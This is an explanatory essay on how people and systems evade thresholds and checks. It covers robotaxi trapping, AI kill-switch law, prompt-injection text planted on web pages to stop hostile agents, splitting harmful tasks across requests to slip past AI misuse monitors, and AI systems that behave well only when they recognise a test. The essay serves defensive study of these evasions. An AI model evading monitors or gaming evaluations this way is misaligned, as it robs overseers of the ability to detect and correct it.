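Traffic cones could still stop robotaxis in late 2026. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, describes a man in Denver who pulls his car in front of Waymo's robotaxis, sets cones around them and throws eggs. The robotaxis treat the cones as marking an area they must not enter. He did this seven times in October alone, at a total cost that Waymo put at roughly $2,000. The district attorney's office declined to press charges because there was no damage. The cones are only part of the explanation, since his car would have stopped a human driver too, at least at first.

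Waymo's bill doesn't include the harm a stopped car does to other people. In July 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reported that vandals had put a Waymo passenger in grave danger and that the car had left the passenger helpless. San Francisco's mayor also complained to the state that Waymo's cars had made the traffic jams on July 4 worse. Nobody had to plan those jams, but someone who wanted to block a street could presumably do it by trapping a few cars.

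Waymo's cars already sometimes drive past cones when they shouldn't, so making them more willing to do so could cause more of these errors. In *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (ABC7, 2026), a San Francisco passenger said that a Waymo on Highway 101 went through the cones of a work zone and then sped up. The company recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June and updated their software, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026). The incidents continued, and in November California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets, as Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*.

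Making Waymo's cars more cautious around cones probably also makes them easier to trap, unless the company finds a way to tell real work zones from cones a stranger has just put down.

### Who can order an AI system to shut down

Most shutdown rules for entire AI systems leave the decision to a person, so an outsider who fakes an emergency has to convince that person. The damage depends on what the person can switch off. Agent Kill Switch, a product from the software company MuleSoft, blocks the credentials an agent needs to do its work. An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Halting the whole account over a false alarm could close a business for the day, which is much worse than the nuisance of losing one session.

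A switch built into hardware could affect many companies at once. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with valid authorization. A similar proposal that year, which Slashdot covered, came with a warning that criminals might target the switch.

In June 2026, the Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5's safeguards led to a worldwide shutdown. After the US government learned of the bypass, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic announced on 30 June, in a notice Willison reproduced, that the government had lifted the controls and that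 access would start to return the next day.

The bypass worked, so this was not a false alarm, and there is no sign that the researchers wanted a shutdown. But the suspension went much further than the order, because Anthropic couldn't cut off access for only the users the order covered. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) describes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has no coherent legal standard for using this power. Without a standard, it is hard to know how much evidence an outsider would have to fake to trigger an order.

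Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in the House of Representatives in July 2026 that would set some rules. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power. They would have to be able to stop the system, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

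- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
- The system escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

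An outsider would find it hard to fake ten deaths, but the definition of lost control has no minimum level of damage. An outsider who used prompt injection to hijack an agent at a power company might cause an incident that meets that definition. The bill has no separate procedure for incidents that outsiders cause or stage, and it doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be.

A company that suspected the incident behind an order was fake would have little time to prove it. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and a failure to answer would count as a rejection. The company might wait a week for a decision, and ignoring the order for that long could cost it up to $140 million in penalties. It could also go to a federal appeals court. Investigators would check whether the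 company had obeyed the order, but the bill doesn't require them to check whether the incident was genuine.

Some of this is hard to avoid, since a shutdown that waited for an appeal would be useless in a real emergency. The bill also limits the damage from a false alarm. An order must be proportionate to the incident, and when writing the rules, the Secretary must consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down or reverting to an earlier version. The company would have to preserve its records, which could later reveal that an incident was faked.

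In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) think it is still dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch and when. A competitor might cause a false shutdown to gain customers, and a hacker might do so to disable a model that defenders use to find security flaws. An outsider could also bet against the company's shares before causing a shutdown, although they would leave trading records, as Phillips did.

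### Planting text to stop hostile agents

Website owners can protect themselves from agents by planting text in their pages. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources for instructions to AI systems, and confirmed about 15,400 instances. Around 4,100 of these were meant to protect personal data or copyrighted material, and 3,100 to expose bots. One template, which appeared 1,181 times on five sites, contains an instruction for the AI system to stop with an error.

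This practice is still rare. In the main source, researchers confirmed such text on only 285 of 24.8 million sites, though their keyword search would have missed unusual wording. The text also seldom works. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, compliance reached 8% at most, and it was about 1% or less when the models received a page with its structure intact.

Text written specifically to halt harmful agents can do much better. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025), since revised to cover newer models, tested this on web agents given 550 harmful tasks, such as collecting personal data. The second page that the agent visited contained one of four kinds of text: a direct command to stop, a legal notice citing laws against computer misuse, a string of characters prepared on a surrogate model, or AutoGuard. AutoGuard is text refined by trial and error to lead the model to conclude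 that its task is illegitimate.

Lee and colleagues also tried each text on GPT-5.2 agents with 250 harmless tasks:

| Planted text | Harmful tasks halted on reading it | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Direct command | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| AutoGuard | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Legal notice | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Optimized string | 6.1% | 48.4% |

The middle column understates the effect, because GPT-5.2 refused many of the harmful tasks before it reached the planted text. Among agents still working when they reached it, AutoGuard's highest stop rate was 98%, for an agent running on Grok 4.3 that could also see images. But every text that halted many harmful agents also ruined most of the harmless work. A shop that put the direct command on its pages would turn away almost every customer who used such an agent.

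Hostile operators can also tell their agents in advance to ignore text meant to stop them. When Lee and colleagues did this, AutoGuard stopped 16.4% of the agents still working, and the direct command stopped 7.7%. Operators can also use a model without safety training. The legal notice stopped such a model in only 0.2% of runs, so it seems to depend on the model's own safety rules. The direct command and AutoGuard still stopped it in 36% and 39% of runs, respectively, probably in part because the model follows instructions it finds on the page.

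The text would probably stop agents less often on real websites than in these tests. The researchers made sure that every agent that got far enough saw the text, whereas a real agent might never open the right page or might discard the part containing it. They also ran each combination of text, model and setup only once, and they measured whether the agent stopped but not whether it had done any harm.

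Lee and colleagues suggest placing the text only where an agent could do real damage, such as on payment or bulk data export pages. This would spare agents that only read product descriptions, but a customer's shopping agent would still stop at the checkout. A competitor could also plant similar text in a customer review and stop shopping agents that the site's owner wanted to let in.

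## Staying just below a known threshold

An adversary who knows a trigger's threshold may be able to avoid setting it off just by staying below it. US banks must tell the government about any cash deposit of more than $10,000. Someone with $29,700 in cash can try to avoid the report by depositing $9,900 on each of three days, a practice called structuring.

### Splitting cash deposits

The reports go to FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects information on financial crime. A report isn't an accusation, and the deposit goes through as usual. Banks add up a customer's cash deposits within a business day, but they don't have to do so across days. FinCEN gives deposits of $9,900 on several days as an example of structuring, and tells banks to report such a pattern as suspicious.

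Each small deposit is legal in itself, and the bank doesn't have to report it. If structuring were not a crime, prosecutors would have to prove the crime that produced the cash, and they would lack reports that might have helped them do so. Congress made structuring a crime in 1986. The offence, listed in the U.S. Code as *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, depends on the depositor's purpose, so it applies even if the money was legally obtained. A regulation quoted in Wolters Kluwer's guide to structuring extends it to any amount of money and any number of banks or days. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, according to FindLaw's text of the statute.

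Staying below the threshold therefore no longer protects someone if a prosecutor can prove they did it to evade the report, but purpose is much harder to prove than an amount. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler paid a casino debt with cheques bought for just under $10,000 each at different banks. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction because prosecutors hadn't shown that the gambler knew structuring was illegal. Congress then amended the statute, according to the law firm Klasing Associates, and prosecutors now need to prove only that the person intended to evade the report.

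The offence also catches people who have committed no other crime. A shop that takes in $9,000 in cash each week makes the same deposits as a criminal who deliberately stays below the reporting threshold. The US tax agency seized money from small businesses on suspicion of structuring even when they had earned the cash legally. It largely stopped doing so in 2014, and Congress restricted the practice in 2019.

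### Evidence of bunching

Banks rarely share their records, so the clearest measurements come from crypto exchanges. In 2019 an international body that sets anti-money-laundering standards told countries to make exchanges check the identity of customers who trade at least 1,000 dollars or euros. Some countries adopted that threshold, some required checks on everyone, and others had no rule yet. *How strong are international standards in practice* (Nershi, 2025) used these differences to test whether customers were avoiding the check.

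Nershi collected trades from July to early September 2020 and counted how many fell into each $10 band around $1,000. Nershi then fitted a smooth curve to the bands further from the threshold to estimate how many trades to expect just below it. On exchanges with the threshold, five of six groups of trades had significantly more just below it than expected. Exchanges that checked everyone, or nobody, had no such excess. The exchanges with the threshold also generally had no excess just below $500 or $1,500, so a preference for round numbers is unlikely to explain the result.

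The size of the effect is less clear. Nershi describes it as two to three times the expected number of trades in most groups, and eight times for Bitcoin trades in yen. But the paper's formula divides the extra trades across the whole range below the threshold by the number expected in an average band, and that range contains ten bands. A result of 2 to 3 therefore means 20% to 30% more trades than expected, and a result of 8 means 80% more.

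The British Virgin Islands introduced the $1,000 threshold on 10 July, partway through the study period. After the change, the share of Bitcoin trades in the $10 band just below $1,000 rose by 7.6 percentage points relative to unregulated exchanges. If the trades counted were evenly spread, the band would hold 2% of them. Nershi had little data from before the change, and Bitcoin trades were already bunching below the threshold before it took effect, perhaps because customers expected the rule.

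The bunching shows that exchanges were failing to act on a pattern visible in their own public data. None of these trades is evidence of a crime. Avoiding the check is a little suspicious, because it is free and customers have to pass it only once, but some people dislike sending identity documents to a crypto exchange.

For cash, the evidence is more indirect. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024) examined ten years of suspicious activity reports and found that reports of structuring rose when many cash businesses closed in spring 2020. A likely reason is that criminals had been hiding their cash in the large deposits of bars and shops, and had to split the money into smaller deposits once those businesses closed. However, the reports cover only structuring that somebody noticed, and banks may have become more watchful during the pandemic.

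### How far people can afford to move

Computer scientists study this behaviour under the name strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model it as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury first publishes a rule *f* that accepts or rejects people based on their features *x*. The Contestant then changes *x* to some *x′*, at a cost *c*(*x*, *x′*), choosing the *x′* that maximizes

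*f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*).

People choose the change that maximizes the value of the decision minus the money and effort spent. They change nothing if they would be accepted anyway or if acceptance is worth no more than the money and effort it would take. In the paper's example, a school admits children partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success at school. Parents can buy books that nobody reads, so the number soon predicts much less.

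Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone with a credit score of 60 or more. Approval is worth $1,000 to an applicant, and each extra point costs $100 in tricks that don't make the applicant more likely to repay, so applicants will pay for at most 10 extra points. If the lender sets the cutoff at 60, almost everyone above 50 gets in. If it sets the cutoff at 70, only people who started at about 60 or higher get in, and these are the people the lender wanted to approve. In general, if approval is worth *g* and each point costs *k*, the lender should raise the cutoff by *g*/*k*.

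The people who pay for this are the honest applicants between 60 and 70, who now have to use the same tricks to get a loan they deserved from the start. It is worse for anyone who finds the tricks more expensive:

| Original score | Bar at 60, $100 per point | Bar at 70, $100 per point | Bar at 70, $200 per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Pays $500, approved | Rejected | Rejected |
| 62 | Approved | Pays $800, approved | Rejected |
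| 67 | Approved | Pays $300, approved | Pays $600, approved |
| 75 | Approved | Approved | Approved |

The applicant with a score of 62 in the last column is creditworthy and gets no loan, because reaching the bar would cost $1,600.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) proved in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that this is a general problem. They define the social burden as the average cost that deserving people would have to pay to be accepted. Under fairly mild assumptions about costs, any bar that gives the lender better accuracy than the ordinary bar also increases the social burden. If one group pays twice as much per point as an otherwise identical group, its burden is twice as large, and the gap in dollars grows as the bar rises. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest that institutions consider bars between the two extremes, which in the example means between 60 and 70.

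Groups can also start with different scores. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so a higher cutoff would burden them more. The scores are real, but Milli and colleagues had to assume how hard it is to raise one. Their model also treats every change as gaming. Someone who raises their score by paying off debts may have become a safer borrower, and a higher cutoff that encourages this does some good.

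Finding the best rule is harder when people can change many features at once. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method that works under some assumptions about how hard features are to change, but showed that the general problem is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, it is intractable even to find a rule that no small adjustment would improve.

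Anthropic made evasion harder in the same way with Fable 5's "safety margin". An attacker has to disguise a request more thoroughly, but a biology student with an innocent question also has more trouble getting an answer. This may especially affect students who are bad at explaining the purpose of a question or who write in a second language.

### Requests that look harmless one at a time

A safeguard that scores each request separately has the same weakness as a rule about single deposits. If someone spreads a harmful task over many requests, each may score low enough to pass. Agents make this more likely because they work in small steps. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), monitors typically caught 65% to 85% of malicious computer tasks. They did better on ordinary malicious prompts, probably because a single click reveals little about its purpose.

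A safeguard that adds up a user's scores, as banks add up a day's deposits, also has to determine whether the requests are related. Suppose it blocks users whose scores total more than 1. Five related requests that score 0.3 each total 1.5, but so do 150 unrelated requests from a busy programmer that score 0.01 each.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much it helps a monitor to see the whole conversation. They tested monitors on 582 harmful and 583 harmless conversations in which a user splits a task across requests to an agent. Each monitor was allowed to wrongly flag at most 10% of the harmless ones. A monitor that saw only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful conversations, and one that saw the whole conversation caught 96%.

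More context didn't help with every kind of attack. When the harmful instruction came from planted text instead of the user, a monitor that read everything and judged the overall purpose of the tasks did little better than guessing. With the same context, a monitor that judged the agent's own actions did well whether the instruction came from the user or from planted text.

A 10% false-positive rate would be far too high for a popular service. If 100 of 100,000 conversations were harmful, the whole-conversation monitor would catch 96 but could wrongly flag 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 1 flag in 100 would be correct. With most of the models tested, monitors also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent had refused the first harmful step and so done no harm. AI models wrote the test conversations, and Pramod and colleagues caution that good results don't show how well a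 monitor would perform against a determined adversary.

A monitor limited to one conversation also can't connect requests made in different sessions or from different accounts. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a defence that compares each new request with all earlier ones, whoever sent them. They trained a small model to place requests that serve the same harmful aim close together, even when they are worded very differently. The defence blocks a new request that lands close to an earlier one, except that a near-copy of an earlier request gets the same decision as the original. It interrupted over 76% of harmful aims while flagging under 0.2% of harmless requests.

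The second figure is small partly because it counts requests instead of people. At 0.2% per request, someone who sends 500 harmless requests has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sets the false-alarm rate per session because one false flag can interrupt an otherwise harmless session. A flag can also lead to more than one lost answer. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI's safeguards for biology let the company suspend accounts and, in extreme cases, contact the police.

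### The privacy cost of remembering

A monitor can connect requests only if somebody keeps a record of them. Anthropic used to store no data from some business customers, but it ended this arrangement for its most capable models on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company would keep requests and answers for 30 days because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Staff could read a conversation only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system had flagged it, and the company logged each time they did so.

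Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. Banks and law firms may not be allowed to show some of their information to an outside reviewer, however carefully chosen. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic was backing away from the requirement by 2 September.

Under the replacement, customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software still looks for patterns across sessions and accounts, but it sends warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, eligible customers could use the models with no retention until the new system was ready, so the company was willing to give up some detection temporarily to keep those customers. The new system should work well against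 a thief using a bank's stolen password, because the bank wants to catch the thief, but less well if the people misusing the model run the company that receives the warnings.

There are easier ways to protect privacy. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a paper on detecting signs of psychological risk in conversations with AI, recommends analysing the model's replies instead of the user's messages, and deleting results once they have served their purpose. Analysing only the replies wouldn't hide much, since a reply often reveals the question. Deleting results early helps anyone who spreads a task over a longer period than the monitor's records cover.

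### Computing-power thresholds in AI law

Lawmakers face a similar choice when they decide which AI models to regulate. A model's danger is hard to measure, so several laws use the amount of training computation instead. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer then has to test the model for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

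These are public triggers, and developers can work out in advance whether they will cross one. For most language models, a good approximation is

training operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold, although the model competed with some that probably exceeded it. DeepSeek was short of advanced chips and had every reason to economize, so this was probably not an attempt to dodge a European law.

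The main argument for a fixed threshold is that everyone can tell whether it applies to them. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that computation is easy to quantify, can be estimated before training starts and tends to rise with a model's capabilities. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies the paperwork. They recommend using a compute threshold as a first filter to identify models for closer review, and advise against using it alone to decide what a developer must do.

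Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for fixed thresholds to be reliable. As training methods improve, for instance, the same ability takes less computation. If the amount needed halves every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today will take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ in two years, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁵ will miss it. Developers can also improve a model by letting it reason for longer when it answers, which adds nothing to the training total. A threshold in dollars, like the $100 million in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, loosens even faster, because the same money buys more computation each year.

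Lowering the threshold to catch efficient models would also catch more harmless ones, and compliance costs would burden a small developer more than Google. The AI Act addresses this by allowing exceptions in both directions. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as risky, and a developer above it can argue that its model isn't. These exceptions make staying just below the threshold less useful, but they also remove some of the certainty that justified a fixed threshold.

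### Tripwires and systems that recognize a test

In all these cases, a person or a company avoids the trigger. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if the AI system itself did so. He described tripwires, which are tests that shut a system down if they detect signs of dangerous behaviour. A tripwire might respond to a sudden jump in ability, or to an attempt to use a forbidden internet connection that is actually a decoy leading to a shutdown switch. Bostrom saw tripwires as most useful during development, and warned that developers might be tempted to make only a small fix after a shutdown and restart the system.

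A tripwire works only if the system behaves during the test as it would elsewhere. Bostrom worried that a capable system with harmful goals would understand that misbehaving early leads to a shutdown, and would cooperate until nobody could stop it. A system can also behave differently in tests without planning to. If its training rewarded good behaviour mostly in situations that resemble tests, it may have learned to behave well only in those.

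Simple, non-AI software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the conditions of an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. US regulators announced in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers had discovered the discrepancy by measuring the cars' exhaust in ordinary traffic.

Suppose an AI system misbehaves in a fraction *p* of real situations, and recognizes a fraction *r* of tests and always behaves well in those. The tests will then show misbehaviour at a rate of

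*p* × (1 − *r*).

If *p* is 10% and *r* is 90%, the expected misbehaviour rate in tests is 1%. A developer who runs 100 independent tests then has a 37% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If the system recognized none of the tests, that chance would be about 1 in 38,000.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a leading AI model often considered that it might be in an evaluation. This doesn't show that the suspicion improved the model's behavior. A system that suspects a test just as often in real use would behave equally well in both settings, so theIMPORTANT factor is how reliably it can tell them apart.

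A stricter standard does little to stop an AI system that can recognize a test. The lender in the earlier example could keep out undeserving applicants by requiring a higher score, because each extra point took them effort or money. The AI system needs almost no effort to behave well for a few minutes, so it can meet a strict standard about as easily as a lenient one.

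## What randomization achieves

A system that can tell when it is being tested can pass by behaving well only during tests. An inspector can make this harder by checking ordinary activity at random times, so that there is no special test to recognize. A designer can also randomize the trigger itself, for example by drawing a new threshold each day.

### How often an inspector has to check

Suppose a violation brings a gain of *G* if nobody inspects and a loss of *P* if somebody does. If the chance of an inspection is *p*, the violator expects

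(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *P*,

which is negative when

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *P*).

If a violator gains 10 when unchecked and loses 90 when caught, the inspector only has to check just over 10% of the time to make violations unprofitable on average. The violator can know this percentage, as long as they can't tell which occasions the inspector will pick.

The formula assumes that an inspection always finds the violation. If it finds only half of them, the inspector has to check twice as often. Here are the rates at which a violation with a gain of 10 just breaks even:

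| Loss if caught | Inspections find every violation | Inspections find half |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10% | 20% |
| 30 | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 91% | No rate is high enough |
| 0 | 100% | No rate is high enough |

The bottom rows describe an attacker with disposable accounts. If the only penalty is losing an account that took a minute to open, spot checks deter nobody, and the inspector has to check everything. Before a service can rely on spot checks, it has to give its users something to lose, such as a deposit or an account that took months to earn. This works for a bank's customers but not for a stranger who plants text on a public web page.

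Real inspectors can also make only a limited number of inspections. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys a theory that started with arms control, where a few inspectors must cover many sites. *Recursive Inspection Games* (Von Stengel, 2014) solves a version of the game in which the violator can see each inspection and count how many remain.

An inspector has one visit to make in a five-day week, and someone wants to commit a single violation, with the same gain of 10 and loss of 90. If the inspector chooses each day with equal probability, the violator waits for the visit and then acts freely. The visit comes before Friday in four weeks out of five, so waiting is worth 8 on average. Von Stengel's formula gives a better plan, which is to choose each of the first four days with a probability of 1 in 14 and Friday with a probability of 10 in 14. Violating on Monday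 and waiting for the visit are then each worth about 2.9 on average. Von Stengel also shows that an inspector who commits to such a plan can expect the other side to obey the law until the inspections run out.

An inspector with a flexible budget can do better still by making a separate draw each day. With an 11% chance of inspection every day, no day is safe, and the average is only about half an inspection per week. But roughly one week in ten would need two or more inspections, so somebody has to be available to do them.

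### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to choose which approach roads would have checkpoints. Previously they had run one checkpoint a day in a repeating order, so anyone who watched long enough could predict the next one. They later used ARMOR for dog patrols too.

ARMOR puts checkpoints on some roads more often than others. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) explains that police first estimate how much an attack by each road would hurt them and benefit the attacker. The program assumes that attackers have watched long enough to learn the checkpoint probabilities but can't predict where the checkpoints will be on a particular day. It then searches for the probabilities that leave the police best off when attackers choose their best response. In one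 illustration, the police have two checkpoints for three roads, two of which lead to valuable targets. ARMOR might cover both of those roads 70% of the time and each of the other two pairs 15% of the time. Each valuable road then has a checkpoint 85% of the time, and the third road has one 30% of the time.

In the model, three dog teams on ARMOR's weighted schedule protected the airport better than six teams assigned to terminals with equal probability. But the comparison uses the police's own estimates of what attackers want. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that the weighted schedules also did better in laboratory games with paid volunteers.

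There is much less evidence from the airport itself. Taylor and colleagues list seven stops in January 2009 that turned up firearms, including one car with 22 guns, and led to five arrests. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues (2009) mention that police reported more arrests after ARMOR arrived. But the police had also received a bigger budget and were running several checkpoints a day instead of one, which should find more guns on any schedule. Arrests are also an awkward measure because a schedule that deterred everybody would produce none, and, as Taylor and colleagues point out, nobody can count the attacks that didn't happen.

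*Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) calls a related program for the Los Angeles metro the only one of these patrol systems that was "truly evaluated in the field". *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that over 21 days in 2013, officers using the program caught significantly more fare evaders than those using the existing approach. An earlier version had failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept pulling officers off their schedules, so the researchers rebuilt it to plan for interruptions. The schedule used for comparison was also random, supplemented by officers' knowledge of the situation that day. The result supports better weighting and planning, but provides little evidence on whether a random patrol beats a predictable one.

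### Fish inspections in Chile

A field trial in Chile compared predictable and unpredictable inspections. The government bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, every September while it reproduces. In the trial, described in *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022), inspectors visited some groups of market vendors on a fixed weekly schedule and others on days that changed from week to week. Vendors caught with illegal hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. The researchers measured sales by sending people posing as shoppers, and the inspectors didn't know about the study.

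Unpredictable inspections reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points compared with markets without inspections. Predictable inspections reduced it by 6 points, which could have been chance. The difference between the two was statistically significant, but not strongly so (*p* = 0.036). Under the predictable schedule, vendors shifted their sales to the days and markets inspectors didn't visit.

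More frequent inspections didn't help. Vendors visited several times a week cut their sales by 7 points, compared with 16 points for those visited once. The gap may be due to chance, but Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak plausibly suggest that each visit also taught vendors how inspectors worked. Vendors learned to keep hake in a cooler behind the stall, or to put it on ice and claim they had bought it before the ban. Random timing doesn't prevent this, because a vendor with a good hiding place doesn't need to know when the inspector is coming.

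Random inspections can also be spread too thin. Suppose two markets each need a 10% chance of inspection to deter sales, and the inspectors can manage a total of 15%. If they split it evenly, each market gets 7.5% and vendors in both keep selling. If they put it all into one market, they deter sales there. With a total of 25%, splitting is better because both markets exceed 10%. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, inspectors with little capacity should likewise concentrate on one place in the long run, even though this makes them predictable.

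### A random threshold

Now suppose the threshold is random. An attacker gains 11 by setting off a trigger, and moving the signal costs 1 per unit. With the threshold fixed at 10, the attack makes a profit of 1. The designer instead draws the threshold uniformly from the range 8 to 12, which keeps the average at 10.

Randomization deters an attacker who has to choose the size of the push in advance. Pushing to 10 fires the trigger half the time, for an average loss of 4.5. Pushing to 12 always fires it but costs 12 to win a prize of 11. Every size in between also loses money.

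An attacker who can push gradually and watch for the trigger to fire avoids this problem. They stop as soon as it fires, so they pay 10 on average and still expect a gain of 1. The random threshold only makes their profit less certain, ranging from a loss of 1 to a gain of 3. They also have no reason to give up halfway, because once they have reached 8, the rest of the push costs at most 4 and the prize is still 11.

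Attackers between these extremes can check only now and then, and each delay makes them push further than they needed to:

| When the attacker, having reached 8, can see whether the trigger has fired | Average cost | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| After 4 more units | 12 | −1 |
| After every 2 units | 11 | 0 |
| Continuously | 10 | 1 |

Neil Phillips's case belongs in the bottom row, because he could watch the rate while his banker sold. A barrier placed at random around 12.50 rand would have cost him about the same on average as one fixed there. An attacker who hides a weapons request in a software package and never sees how the victim's scanner responds is nearer the top row, unless they can practise on a copy of the scanner.

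Random thresholds work better against dodging. Suppose a dodger gains 1 for each unit they take and loses everything if the trigger fires. Against a fixed threshold of 10, they take just under 10. Against the random one, taking *x* units (for *x* between 8 and 12) is worth

*x* × (12 − *x*) / 4

on average. That comes to 5 at 10 units, 6.75 at 9 and 8 at 8, so the dodger retreats to 8. If US banks had to report cash deposits above a secret amount drawn each day between $8,000 and $12,000, someone with $29,700 who wanted to be sure of avoiding a report would need four deposits instead of three.

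A fixed threshold of 8 would have the same effect on the dodger as a random threshold between 8 and 12, but it would catch more innocent people. If harmless signals are spread evenly between 8 and 12, the fixed threshold flags all of them, while the random one flags half on average, the same as a fixed threshold of 10. Compared with a fixed threshold of 10, the random threshold therefore makes the dodger retreat to 8 without adding false positives on average. Widening the range to 4 to 16 doesn't push the dodger any lower. The dodger's best choice is still 8, now with a one-in-three chance of getting caught.

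The dodger retreats only because a failed attempt is expensive. If failing costs nothing, the dodger can simply keep trying.

### Repeated tries

Suppose a check misses a harmful item 5% of the time and makes a fresh random decision on each attempt. The chance of getting the item through at least once in 20 tries is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

A fixed check with the same average miss rate gives the same answer each time, so resubmitting a rejected item is pointless. But an attacker who finds an item that passes a fixed check can use it forever:

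| What the attacker does | Chance of success, fixed check | Chance of success, check redrawn each time |
|---|---|---|
| Submits one item once | 5% | 5% |
| Submits the same item 20 times | 5% | 64% |
| Submits 20 unrelated items | 64% | 64% |
| Reuses an item that has already passed | 100% | 5% |

Which check is safer therefore depends on how many successes the attacker needs. Someone trying to get a malicious file into a company needs only one, and a check that is redrawn for each attempt gives them a new chance every time. A spammer needs the same message to pass a million times, and the redrawn check would stop 95% of the copies.

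A penalty for failing changes this. An attacker who passes 5% of the time fails an average of 19 times for each success, so a prize of 10 isn't worth pursuing if the penalty for each failure exceeds about 0.53. Losing even cheap accounts might deter attackers if the service detects every failed attempt and closes an account each time. The designer can also reuse earlier decisions, as the TwinGate defence does when it gives a near-copy of a request the same answer as the original. That stops simple resubmission but not an attacker who rewrites the request each time.

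### Random noise in machine-learning defences

Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, added randomness to both the training and the use of spam filters and intrusion detectors, and found that they became harder to evade. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) showed how an attacker could respond. A naive attacker who probed a randomized detector drew the wrong conclusions from its answers, but one who sent each probe several times and discarded those that got inconsistent answers raised the attack's success rate by 16.7%.

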